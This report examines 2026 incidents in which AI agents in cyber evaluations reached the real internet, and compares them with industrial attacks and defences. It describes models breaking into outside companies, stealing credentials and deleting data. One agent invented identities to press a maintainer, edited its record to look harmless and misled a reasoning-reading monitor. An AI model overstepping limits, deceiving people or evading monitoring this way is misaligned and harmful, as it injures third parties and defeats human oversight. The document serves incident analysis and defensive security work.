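Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, which it described a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three happened in an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that helps Anthropic test its models. The two companies had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither noticed the open connection until the review.

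Anthropic used AI in its first search for the relevant transcripts, and the search missed a set of them. Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which was preparing an independent review. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring about the method, and nothing else as severe. There may still be milder incidents that it missed.

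| Model | Why it went outside the test | Effect on outsiders | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally made its target unreachable | It took control of a third party's machine and read one person's details | It ran out of tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | It took credentials and user data, and deleted a user account | The company's server stopped responding |
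| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | It broke into one company's systems | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It tried to solve the task by publishing a malicious package | The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model entered one company's database | The session timed out |

PyPI's security systems removed Mythos 5's package less than an hour after it was published. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database. Storing such credentials in a scanner that runs untrusted code is risky.

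In July, Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 case the most serious in its effects, because the model had reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. By then Anthropic had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### Deliberate internet access at AISI

AISI did 122 test runs with seven models to compare two simulated networks, and found 19 actions outside the scope of the test in 10 of those runs, according to its *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the Mythos 5 actions came from nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The number of runs is more informative than the number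 of actions, because most of the 19 actions were steps in one agent's sustained effort.

That agent, a copy of Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it had not properly checked whether the project was related to its target. The agent invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and kept trying. The maintainer refused. XenoSpectrum reports that the attack continued until the agent reached its token limit.

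The agent also sent real people messages and files, some of them harmful. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. These notes were on a public website, whereas OpenAI's agents had shared theirs on an internal mirror. In Anthropic's four incidents, each model worked alone.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were careful. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called the attack on the open-source project its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to.

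On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, so agents that avoided unusual traffic might have continued for longer.

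AISI's sandbox kept the agents away from the institute's other systems, as intended, and no agent tried to break out. But the sandbox did not protect people elsewhere on the internet, which would have required outbound controls. AISI already used detailed outbound controls in all its other evaluations.

The agents had internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI had accepted the risk of this access with earlier models and said it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Citing AISI's technical report, the legal news service Out-Law noted that the agents also had no explicit instructions about what they must not do online.

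Some prompts also mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of the ten runs with these instructions. Agents in some other runs went beyond the test even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly, so the mistake does not explain all of the behaviour.

Out-Law also reported that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful new models. That seems unlikely for AISI, which has no model to sell. GitHub also confirmed that some of the agents' activity had broken its terms of service, and it helped remove what the agents left behind. Anthropic's incidents are harder for outsiders to check because the company has not named the affected organisations, though it published a lightly edited transcript of the Mythos 5 incident.

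Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, the Indian Express reported that Google's model had broken into three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). METR (2026), however, said an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

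### Was it misconfiguration or misalignment?

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told they were offline, so Anthropic thought it arguably reasonable for them to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped when it identified its target as real.

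Anthropic changed its view over the next six weeks. By 9 September it had concluded that the models also showed biased reasoning and recklessness, which it considered two kinds of misalignment. In biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In recklessness, it continues with a task even when this could harm others. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written.

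The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5. It had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, so researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised signs of a real system in only about 1% of its actions. The comparison is a little unfair, because anyone told they are in a simulation has a reason to discount realistic details.

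In another experiment that addressed that objection, the researchers returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, added clearer signs that the internet was real, and ran the model again many times. In about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, the model wrote that its target might be real, but it went ahead as often as before. If an honest mistake had been the main cause, correcting it should have made the attack less common.

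When Mythos 5 was told outright that it was contacting a live system on the public internet, it no longer published the package by its original route in any run, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, usually recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had authorised the attack. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. When a notice on the company's system said that access was not permitted, the share of runs in which the model still interacted with the site fell from about 69% to 23%. A firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Clear limits in the original prompt would probably have prevented this incident.

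In its July account, Anthropic treated the research model's decision to stop by itself as a sign of progress. When researchers replayed the moment at which the model recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original decision may have been mostly luck.

Anthropic still thinks that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environment had been offline. The models could still have been misaligned, because the open connection gave them an opportunity but did not determine how they used it. AISI's case makes it harder to blame everything on the false statement about internet access, because AISI deliberately gave its agents access and Mythos 5 still attacked outsiders.

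AISI's researchers reached a similar conclusion in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They recreated the evaluation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says it thinks it is in a test.

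### Training and newer models

Anthropic did not find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it identified a decision that probably contributed. It had trained two versions of the model, one with deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure instead of working around the obstacle, and one without these tasks. Staff found the version without them much more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse, within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake.

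Newer models behaved better in Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary test, because the AI system that ran the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

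According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, but AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised an evaluation. Anthropic's results also leave room for doubt, because its newer models took harmful actions in these experiments only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. More simulations of the same kind are unlikely to settle how the models would treat a real company.

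### METR's investigation

Almost all the evidence about Anthropic's four incidents comes from Anthropic, and METR's investigation is meant to provide an outside check. By early September, Anthropic had signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The investigation was to last eight weeks at first, compared with the six days that Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers would have the same level of access to internal systems as employees.

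METR's findings on the four incidents do not appear to be public yet. On 20 October, METR published a separate document, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assesses part of a report Anthropic wrote in August. The reviewers relied only on that report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

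AISI also planned an independent review by METR, which XenoSpectrum still described as forthcoming in late October.

### New rules for outside testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the incidents. It resumed them with a set of practices for every organisation that tests these models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the practices, which Anthropic says it also follows itself. Most of them correspond to a failure in one of the summer's incidents.

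| Practice | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Keep tests offline by default, and check this before every evaluation | Irregular's environment was online, and neither company knew |
| Have the model try to escape the sandbox first, under close supervision | OpenAI's models found an unknown flaw in the package mirror |
| Confirm that the task can be solved | Some of AISI's prompts ruled out the intended solution |
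| State the permitted targets, actions and network limits as instructions | Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where to search, and AISI's did not say what agents must not do online |
| Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that leaves its scope | Anthropic found its incidents weeks or months later, and AISI had only general security monitoring |

The isolation check is probably the most valuable, because it works regardless of what the model does. All four of Anthropic's incidents depended on an open connection. One dates from January, so the environment had probably been exposed for about six months, and one successful check in that time could have prevented the later incidents.

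AISI had chosen to open the connection, so a check would not have helped. It needed to reconsider that choice, and it now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. AISI (2026) also said that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Checking beforehand that each task was solvable would have missed the problem in two of Anthropic's four cases. The research model's target worked until it shut down automatically, and the early version of Opus 4.6 broke its own target during the run. Opus 4.6 then tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the evaluation harness made the command fail, and it tried seven more times before the session ended. A working way to quit might have prevented both incidents. When researchers replayed the research model's case and let it quit without penalty, it did so in every run within four turns of finding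 its target gone.

Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection open, the second sentence is false and gives the model no guidance about what to do, while the first still applies.

Even a clear instruction may become less effective during a long run, though. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it of the task's limits immediately before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The real runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a rule at the top of the prompt needs a network control to enforce it.

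Live monitoring can also fail, because the monitored model's reasoning can mislead the monitor. Anthropic tested an existing monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.8, on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But OpenAI's agents had often written openly about their attack, so reading their reasoning would have helped. A tester therefore probably needs one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that sees only the actions. The same weakness could have affected Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, because Claude was the reviewer there too.

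Anthropic says its newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch these behaviours. It built them after the incidents, so a new kind of attack would be a harder test.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. With help from the NCSC, it tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reported on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its work. AISI also began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

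A model tested without the internet may seem less dangerous than it is, because real attackers can look things up and download tools. Anthropic still allows tests that need a connection, but for unreleased models it first works with the tester to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. AISI is building more selective network controls to keep its tests realistic. These would let an agent download the software it needs but not create an account or message a stranger.

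## What the cases share and where the comparison fails

The table below compares the industrial and AI cases. Time to detection runs from the earliest known misuse until someone recognised it, and some of the starting dates, including TRITON's, are uncertain. The Medtronic and fine-tuning rows describe weaknesses that researchers demonstrated but no known attack has used.

| Case | Channel | Privilege held | Control that failed | Who detected it | Time to detection | Consequence |
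|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Havex, 2013–14 | Vendors' download pages | Code on engineers' computers | Website security | Security companies | About a year until public exposure | Spying on industrial networks |
| TRITON, 2017 | Engineering workstation | Reprogramming safety controllers | Buffer-zone firewall, key switch | Petro Rabigh and Saudi Aramco staff | At least three months | Two shutdowns |
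| Medtronic, 2018 | Update network | Installing software on pacemaker programmers | Check on the origin of updates | Outside researchers | No known attack | Network route closed for nearly 16 months |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Orion updates | Privileged position in customers' networks | Protection of the build system | FireEye, a customer | Nearly ten months after the first malicious build | Fewer than 100 customers hacked, by SolarWinds' estimate |
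| Viasat, 2022 | Modem management network | Commands to modems | VPN appliance | Viasat | Minutes, but entry date unknown | Tens of thousands of customers cut off |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Remote access gateways | Administrator on substation equipment | Password-only logins, default passwords | Not published | At least three weeks at some farms | Damaged controllers |
| Large Polish heating plant, 2025 | Remote access, software distribution | Administrator on the plant's computers | Login without a second factor | The plant's security tool | Immediate for the destructive program, after months of earlier signs | Most damage prevented |
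| Smaller Polish heating plant, 2025 | Private mobile network | Administrator on a controller | Default password, no separation between devices | CERT Polska | About a week | Turbine stopped briefly |
| US water utilities, 2026 | Internet-facing controllers | Changing addresses and passwords | Isolation from the internet | Utilities | Not published | Lost pressure or flooding at some utilities |
| DigiCert, 2026 | Support staff's view of accounts | Collecting approved certificates | Security software on one computer | DigiCert and outsiders | One day to two weeks | Malware with valid signatures |
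| Fine-tuning, 2023–26 | Fine-tuning service | Changing a customer's copy | Data screening, safety tests | Researchers | No known attack | None known outside experiments |
| Trivy and LiteLLM, 2026 | Scanner in the build process | Credentials for publishing releases | Separation of scanner and credentials | FutureSearch, a user | 79 minutes for LiteLLM | More than 119,000 malicious downloads |
| Mercor, 2026 | LiteLLM package | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Data theft of unconfirmed extent |
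| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Evaluator's login | Requests to a restricted model | Limits on who could use the login | Bloomberg's source made it public | Two weeks until publication | Unauthorised use |
| Anthropic's business systems, 2026 | Third-party software | Access to sales, HR and IT systems | Security of suppliers' software | Anthropic, in part | Not published | Some business records exposed |
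| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Package mirror | Shared login, then administrator rights | Outbound controls that exempted the mirror | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | About two days at Hugging Face, eight at OpenAI | Private code and data copied |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Partner's test environment | Open internet connection | Isolation that nobody had checked | Anthropic's own review | Up to seven months | Intrusions into outside organisations |
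| AISI's tests, 2026 | Test network with internet access | Open internet connection | Outbound limits, live monitoring | AISI's security monitoring | Three days | Failed attack on an open-source project |

### Four proposed patterns

Many of these attackers reached their target through a trusted intermediary. F-Secure described Havex this way because the attackers broke into vendors' websites to reach the vendors' customers. Almost any firewall or workstation stands between an intruder and a target, so the term needs a limit. If it means an outside supplier or a shared service, roughly half of the 16 actual intrusions fit, including SolarWinds, LiteLLM and OpenAI's package mirror. TRITON doesn't fit, because the intruders used the plant's own workstation. Neither do the attacks on the Polish farms and the US water utilities, where attackers went straight to gateways and controllers that were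 reachable from the internet, or the AISI case, where AISI had opened the connection itself.

The misuse of legitimate functions appears in more of the cases but is less informative. A maintenance channel exists to make changes, so anyone who attacks through one will probably use its normal functions at some point. The pattern best fits Viasat's modem commands and Mythos Preview, where forum users sent ordinary requests through someone else's login. Other attacks depended on a software flaw at the decisive step. OpenAI's agents could use their existing login to leave each other messages, but they needed a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet. Cathedral's agents also used software flaws to get into Anthropic's business systems.

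Medtronic's update network and Anthropic's tests essentially relied on one layer of security. Most of the other organisations nominally had several layers, but these depended on each other. At the large Polish heating plant, CERT Polska found that an intruder who passed the first login did not always need a second, because the remote access portal stored some users' credentials for the next machine. At the wind and solar farms, one gateway handled both remote login and network separation.

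A better statement of this pattern is that layers fail together when they share a weak point. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion and now calls for overlapping controls that work independently. The cases support this fairly well because they also include layers that worked. A Triconex key in the "run" position blocked new code after the firewall and the workstation had failed. Decoy files exposed the destructive program at the large heating plant after the antivirus software had missed it.

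Weak signals preceded the discovery of several attacks. At Petro Rabigh the signal was the June shutdown, and at OpenAI it was the warnings in May and June. Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* relays a Wired report that the US Justice Department noticed unusual traffic from a server running a trial version of Orion in late May 2020, but did not realise what it had found.

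"Dismissed" is too harsh a word for some of these responses. Schneider tested the processors from Petro Rabigh, and SolarWinds called in two security companies after a customer's report, but neither found the cause. The word fits OpenAI better, because its staff had confirmed the agents' activity on 27 June and still let the run continue. It does not fit Viasat or AISI, which acted soon after their first known alerts, or Anthropic, where nobody had noticed anything wrong.

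Hindsight also makes these signals look clearer than they were. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), a reconstruction of TRITON for the US Department of Energy, counted 41 signs that the intruders could have left before the August shutdown, and judged that staff had a good chance of noticing 14 of them. It estimated that spotting these signs earlier could have cut the time to understand and respond to the attack to less than ten days. But plant staff also see many odd events that turn out to be harmless, and a count of signs before one known attack gives little indication of how many false alarms they would have had to investigate.

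A fifth pattern is unclear responsibility, which may explain some of the missed signals. Phil Neray of the security company CyberX told Dark Reading that Petro Rabigh had not clearly defined which team had to make sure security controls were in place and working. At OpenAI, one team saw the message board in May, but the leaders handling the July response did not know about it. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about whether their tests were online. In each case, a technical control failed partly because nobody clearly had the job of checking it.

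### Where an AI company differs from a plant

Many industrial processes become safer when they stop. The FBI says the attack on Petro Rabigh did not reach its full effect because the plant shut down automatically and the malware was discovered. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the August outage lasted ten days and cost about $938,000 in lost revenue. But some services, such as a water utility or a heating plant in December, cannot stop without causing hardship.

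An AI developer can stop a test more easily, but stopping it does not recover anything already copied. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the research model's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the copies it could find elsewhere on its systems, which was possible only because it controlled the machines that held them. If a thief has the weights, the owner has no equivalent of a safe state.

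The evaluation cases also differ from the industrial ones because the system under test was itself the intruder. Plant operators try to keep attackers away from their equipment, whereas a cyber evaluation deliberately gives a model tools and a task that involves attacking something, and relies on the sandbox to contain the result. Removing one set of agents may not be enough. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in the mirror and used it to regain administrator access.

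Anthropic could replay its incidents with different evidence, which nobody can do with the people behind TRITON. A developer can also retrain the model, but training may make the problem worse, as it probably did at OpenAI.

AI research systems also change much faster than plants. OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. The models change too, and AISI had not updated its decision to allow internet access as they did. An isolation test from January may therefore be weak evidence about the same network, or a newer model, in July.

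Fast change can also help. OpenAI removed the mirror from its research sandboxes soon after the incident, while some plants kept vulnerable Triconex controllers for years after a fix came out. An AI company can probably repair a known weakness sooner than a plant can, but it has to check more often that the repair still works.

### The pairs, revisited

Comparing a plant part with an AI part requires evidence from both sides, so the table below rates each pair by the side with weaker evidence. "Threat lists only" means that published lists or official guidance describe the danger on that side, but none of the incidents above shows it.

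| Plant part and AI part | Evidence from plants | Evidence from AI companies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering workstation and cluster administration console | TRITON | RAND lists stolen credentials and attacks on access controls | Threat lists only |
| Controller program and model weights | TRITON changed what safety controllers would do | Experiments and published lists cover poisoning | Threat lists only |
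| Vendor update and software package | Havex and SolarWinds | LiteLLM and Mercor | Supported by an incident |
| Vendor's maintenance connection and fine-tuning service | Official warnings about vendor access | Experiments changed only the customer's copy | Unsupported |
| Security test and evaluation harness | NIST warns that tests can spread into a plant | OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI | Threat lists only |
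| Safety instrumented system and sandbox | TRITON | OpenAI | Supported by an incident, but only for the way in |

OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster from inside the sandboxed environment. They did not take over an administrator's console, so the administration console does not get a higher mark. The software package pair is also an incomplete match, because although Mercor supplies AI developers, no frontier model developer has confirmed that a malicious LiteLLM release came in through its package mirror.

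The last two cases, Petro Rabigh and OpenAI, are more alike than they first appeared. In both, the protective system needed a maintenance service, and the intruder used that service to get in. But Petro Rabigh's safety controllers stopped the process when they detected a fault, whereas nothing in OpenAI's sandboxes stopped the tests when the agents left.

Fine-tuning is the poorest match, because a fine-tuning customer changes a separate copy of the model, while a plant's vendor can change equipment that the whole plant depends on. An outside evaluator's login is closer to a vendor's maintenance connection, since both give another organisation access to something sensitive to do a job. The Mythos Preview case supports that comparison, although the forum users could use the model but not change it.

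### Has anyone stolen frontier weights this way?

No incident in the table involves a publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. Even in the Mythos Preview case, the group is only known to have used the model.

Frontier weights have leaked in other ways. RAND counted two leaks, which the press reported in March 2023 for a Meta model and in January 2024 for a Mistral model. Meta had given its model to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked Mistral's. Both developers had already let a copy leave their own systems, so neither leak shows that an attacker can take closely held weights through a maintenance tool.

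The lack of a confirmed theft is only moderately reassuring, because a company may not notice that someone has copied its weights, or may notice and not disclose it.

### How much can so few cases show?

The table has fewer independent cases than rows. Officials or investigators have linked Havex, TRITON, SolarWinds, Viasat and the Polish attacks to Russia, so the industrial cases may partly reflect one country's methods and targets. Attackers used Trivy to reach LiteLLM, then LiteLLM to reach Mercor. The evaluation incidents all came from cyber tests with reduced safeguards, and Mythos 5 was involved in both Anthropic's and AISI's incidents.

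Disclosure is also selective. In 2014, F-Secure suspected that attackers had altered software at more vendors than the three it had found, according to ARN's *New Havex malware variants target industrial control system SCADA users*. Netresec learned of a second altered eWON product from another researcher's paper, which came out a few hours after Netresec's public talk. CERT Polska (2026) first made the attack on the smaller Polish heating plant public more than seven months after it happened.

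Companies also influence what outsiders can examine. OpenAI asked its outside reviewers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Legal reporting duties may not fill this gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach.

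This selection probably biases the comparison. Faults in the malware helped to expose both TRITON and LiteLLM, so clumsy attacks may be over-represented. The detection times exclude undiscovered intrusions, which could be the longest. There is also no count of companies that used shared credentials or default passwords without being attacked, so the table cannot be used to estimate how likely an attack is or how much a given control reduces the risk.

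RAND tried to address part of this problem by asking experts. It included a route of attack if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought the route new but likely, or if several said that unpublished cases existed. This covers attacks that victims never disclosed, but outsiders cannot check the unpublished evidence.

Selective disclosure can distort estimates of how often a control fails, but repeated, documented failures of the same control are still informative. A gateway or an exception to a network rule undid the network separation at Petro Rabigh, Viasat, the Polish farms and OpenAI. These organisations had different equipment and investigators, and the intruders at OpenAI were not human, so the weakness is unlikely to be peculiar to one company.

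The most useful evidence comes from comparing systems within a single incident, such as Polish status computers with and without the default password, Triconex controllers with the key in "program" or "run", and SolarWinds servers with and without internet access. Each comparison has its own control group, so the results depend much less on which other incidents stayed secret. Systems were not randomly assigned to these groups, and a site that changes its passwords may be more careful in other ways too, but this evidence is still much better than a count of publicly reported incidents.

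## Which security controls carried over to AI

A safeguard adopted from another sector may protect an AI company less well if the company's systems fail in different ways from that sector's.

A control counts as carried over if it addresses the same failure in plants and AI companies, a frontier developer has documented adopting it, and there is evidence that it works. Evidence from an AI company counts for more than evidence from a plant. Most of the documentation comes from Anthropic, so a competitor that has the same controls but publishes less about them will look worse here than it is.

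### Blocking outbound traffic by default

Under industrial security standards, every connection needs a justification. IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control systems, has operators group equipment with the same protection needs into zones and connect the zones only through defined routes. At the higher security levels, a zone's boundary must block all traffic that the operator has not specifically allowed. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection standards for North America's power grid. For the more important control systems, these require operators to deny traffic by default in both directions and to record a reason for each exception.

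Anthropic adopted this approach during a company-wide security effort that began in April 2026. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating, and retired some services shared by several systems. OpenAI has been making similar changes since the Hugging Face incident.

Petro Rabigh's firewall and OpenAI's package mirror failed in the same way: each gave intruders a route across a boundary that appeared secure as designed. OpenAI's outbound block also provides some evidence that the control works at an AI company, because it stopped one agent from connecting directly to the internet, though not from going through the mirror.

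NERC's rule about recording a reason for an exception would not have prevented this, since OpenAI had a good reason. Technical controls also have to limit an exception to its purpose, so that a mirror can fetch packages from approved sources and do nothing else. OpenAI is closing such indirect routes, and high-risk workloads that need web content may now get it only from a service that supplies cached copies.

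After the July incidents, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. The monitors found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own sandbox to reach outside resources. They found misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise beyond the sandbox. This is fairly encouraging, but Anthropic did the review itself, and an earlier AI-assisted search of its records had missed an incident. The block on Anthropic's clusters also did not protect Irregular's test environment, which was outside them.

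### Limiting how fast data can leave

A computing cluster has to send out some data, such as answers to customers. A rate limit restricts how much can leave per second. This protects model weights because they are much larger than the text a service sends out. A service that sent out a million tokens a second, at roughly four bytes each, would need about four megabytes a second.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls introduced alongside Claude Opus 4, including limits on the rate at which data can leave the company's systems. Anthropic said that many of the other controls followed the practice of other security-conscious organisations, but that these limits were more specific to protecting model weights. They would do little for an industrial plant, because a harmful command to a controller may be only a few bytes long.

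The company has not published its limits, so the table uses two possible rates to illustrate how long it would take to copy a one-terabyte checkpoint and a compressed version a quarter of that size.

| Outbound limit | One terabyte | 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | About 28 hours | About 7 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 2.9 days |

The delay helps only if someone notices the theft before it finishes. OpenAI took about eight days to detect its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In that time, a thief limited to one megabyte a second could have copied about 0.7 terabytes, but at ten megabytes a second the thief would have finished copying the checkpoint on the second day.

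Several things would weaken the protection:

- Developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run, and a smaller copy leaves sooner.
- A limit on each connection does much less than a limit on the total if a cluster has many connections.
- Developers sometimes have to move whole models, for instance to a new data centre, and any exemption for these transfers is a gap.
- An intruder with administrator rights over the network might raise the limit.
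- A rate limit does not apply to a drive that someone carries out of the building.

Rate limits also do nothing against poisoned training data or misuse of a model through a stolen login, and they do very little against the theft of algorithmic insights.

In 2025, Anthropic called its limits on outbound data preliminary and expected them eventually to make it very difficult to steal weights without being detected. In its February 2026 risk report, it made the more modest claim that they make copying "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". There appears to be no public test of how well they do this. A side benefit was that Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its systems before it could limit the flow.

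### Physical keys and second approvals

The key switch on a Triconex controller stopped TRITON's operators wherever staff had set it correctly. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is a small hardware device that employees use to log in. Anyone who needs access to model weights must authenticate with this device, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. IEC 62443 similarly requires control systems at its highest security level to support dual approval for actions that could seriously affect the industrial process.

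A hardware key is weaker proof that someone is physically present than the key switch, because an employee can use it at a computer far from the weights, while turning the switch requires a person at the controller. The hardware key does stop an intruder who has only stolen a password. In 2018, Google told the security journalist Brian Krebs that it knew of no successful phishing of its more than 85,000 employees' work accounts since it began requiring such keys in early 2017. This is good evidence that the keys work against phishing, a common attack, though it comes from Google itself.

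Requiring a second approver guards against an insider or a compromised account acting alone. Nobody has published a case in which this stopped a theft of weights, and people may approve routine requests carelessly. Anthropic found that its staff's review of commands written by its coding agent seemed weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Reviewers had become less cautious because almost every command was harmless. Requests for weights are presumably much rarer and more serious, so approvers should review them more carefully.

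Neither control covers software that continuously uses model weights. A training job or customer-facing server loads them without anyone's approval, and OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights through credentials that belonged to software. Anthropic has since reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid. A stolen credential should therefore fail for these operations on the thief's own machine, but it could still work on a company machine the thief has taken over.

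Anthropic designed these protections for criminals, activists and less sophisticated insiders. Its 2025 and February 2026 reports both exclude state-backed groups that specifically target the company, which RAND places at its two highest levels, and insiders who already have access to the weights.

### Signatures, from software to cars to models

A signature check could have exposed the altered Havex installers but not the SolarWinds backdoor. Some newer systems check more than the final signature.

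Uptane, an open standard for updating car software, is designed to limit the damage if an intruder takes over an update server. The carmaker keeps two repositories. One holds a list of every approved file, which staff sign with keys kept offline. The other runs online and specifies which files each car should install. A car installs a file only if the records in both repositories match, so an intruder who controls the online repository can send a car the wrong approved file but cannot introduce an unapproved one. The signed lists also expire, which lets a car detect that someone is withholding newer updates.

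Uptane would probably have stopped an attack like Havex, but it would have let the SolarWinds backdoor through because the company's own process would have put the file on the approved list. Provenance, a signed record of how a file was built, including its source code and the system that built it, comes closer to addressing that attack. The malicious LiteLLM releases never went through the project's release process, so they would have failed any check that required such a record. For SolarWinds, provenance would have helped only if the build system could not falsify its own record.

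AI developers have adopted some of these controls for ordinary software. For code repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes and a cryptographic signature on each one. Its build process also checks signatures, using SLSA, an industry framework for software provenance.

Signing the models themselves is newer. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released the first stable version of a tool for this, developed with companies including Google and Nvidia. The tool hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes, so that users can detect a change to any file. Nvidia signs the models in its public catalogue. Signatures would be useful after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where users had to rely mostly on the company's assurance that nobody had altered its public models.

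Provenance is harder to establish for a model than for a program. SolarWinds now repeats its software builds and compares the results. A frontier developer cannot afford to do this with a training run, and a repeat would usually produce slightly different weights anyway, so the developer has to rely on records of the original run. If staff later discovered poisoned documents in the training data, they could use good records to work out which checkpoints had been trained on them.

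No frontier developer appears to have published a case in which a model's signature or provenance record revealed tampering.

### Limits on vendor access

NERC's rules require grid operators to be able to see which vendors are connected to their more important control systems and to disconnect those vendors. Remote users must go through an intermediate system and log in with more than one form of identification. Since April 2026, similar duties to identify and disable vendor access have applied to less critical sites. IEC 62443 sets requirements for plants and, in a separate part, for the companies that install and maintain their control systems.

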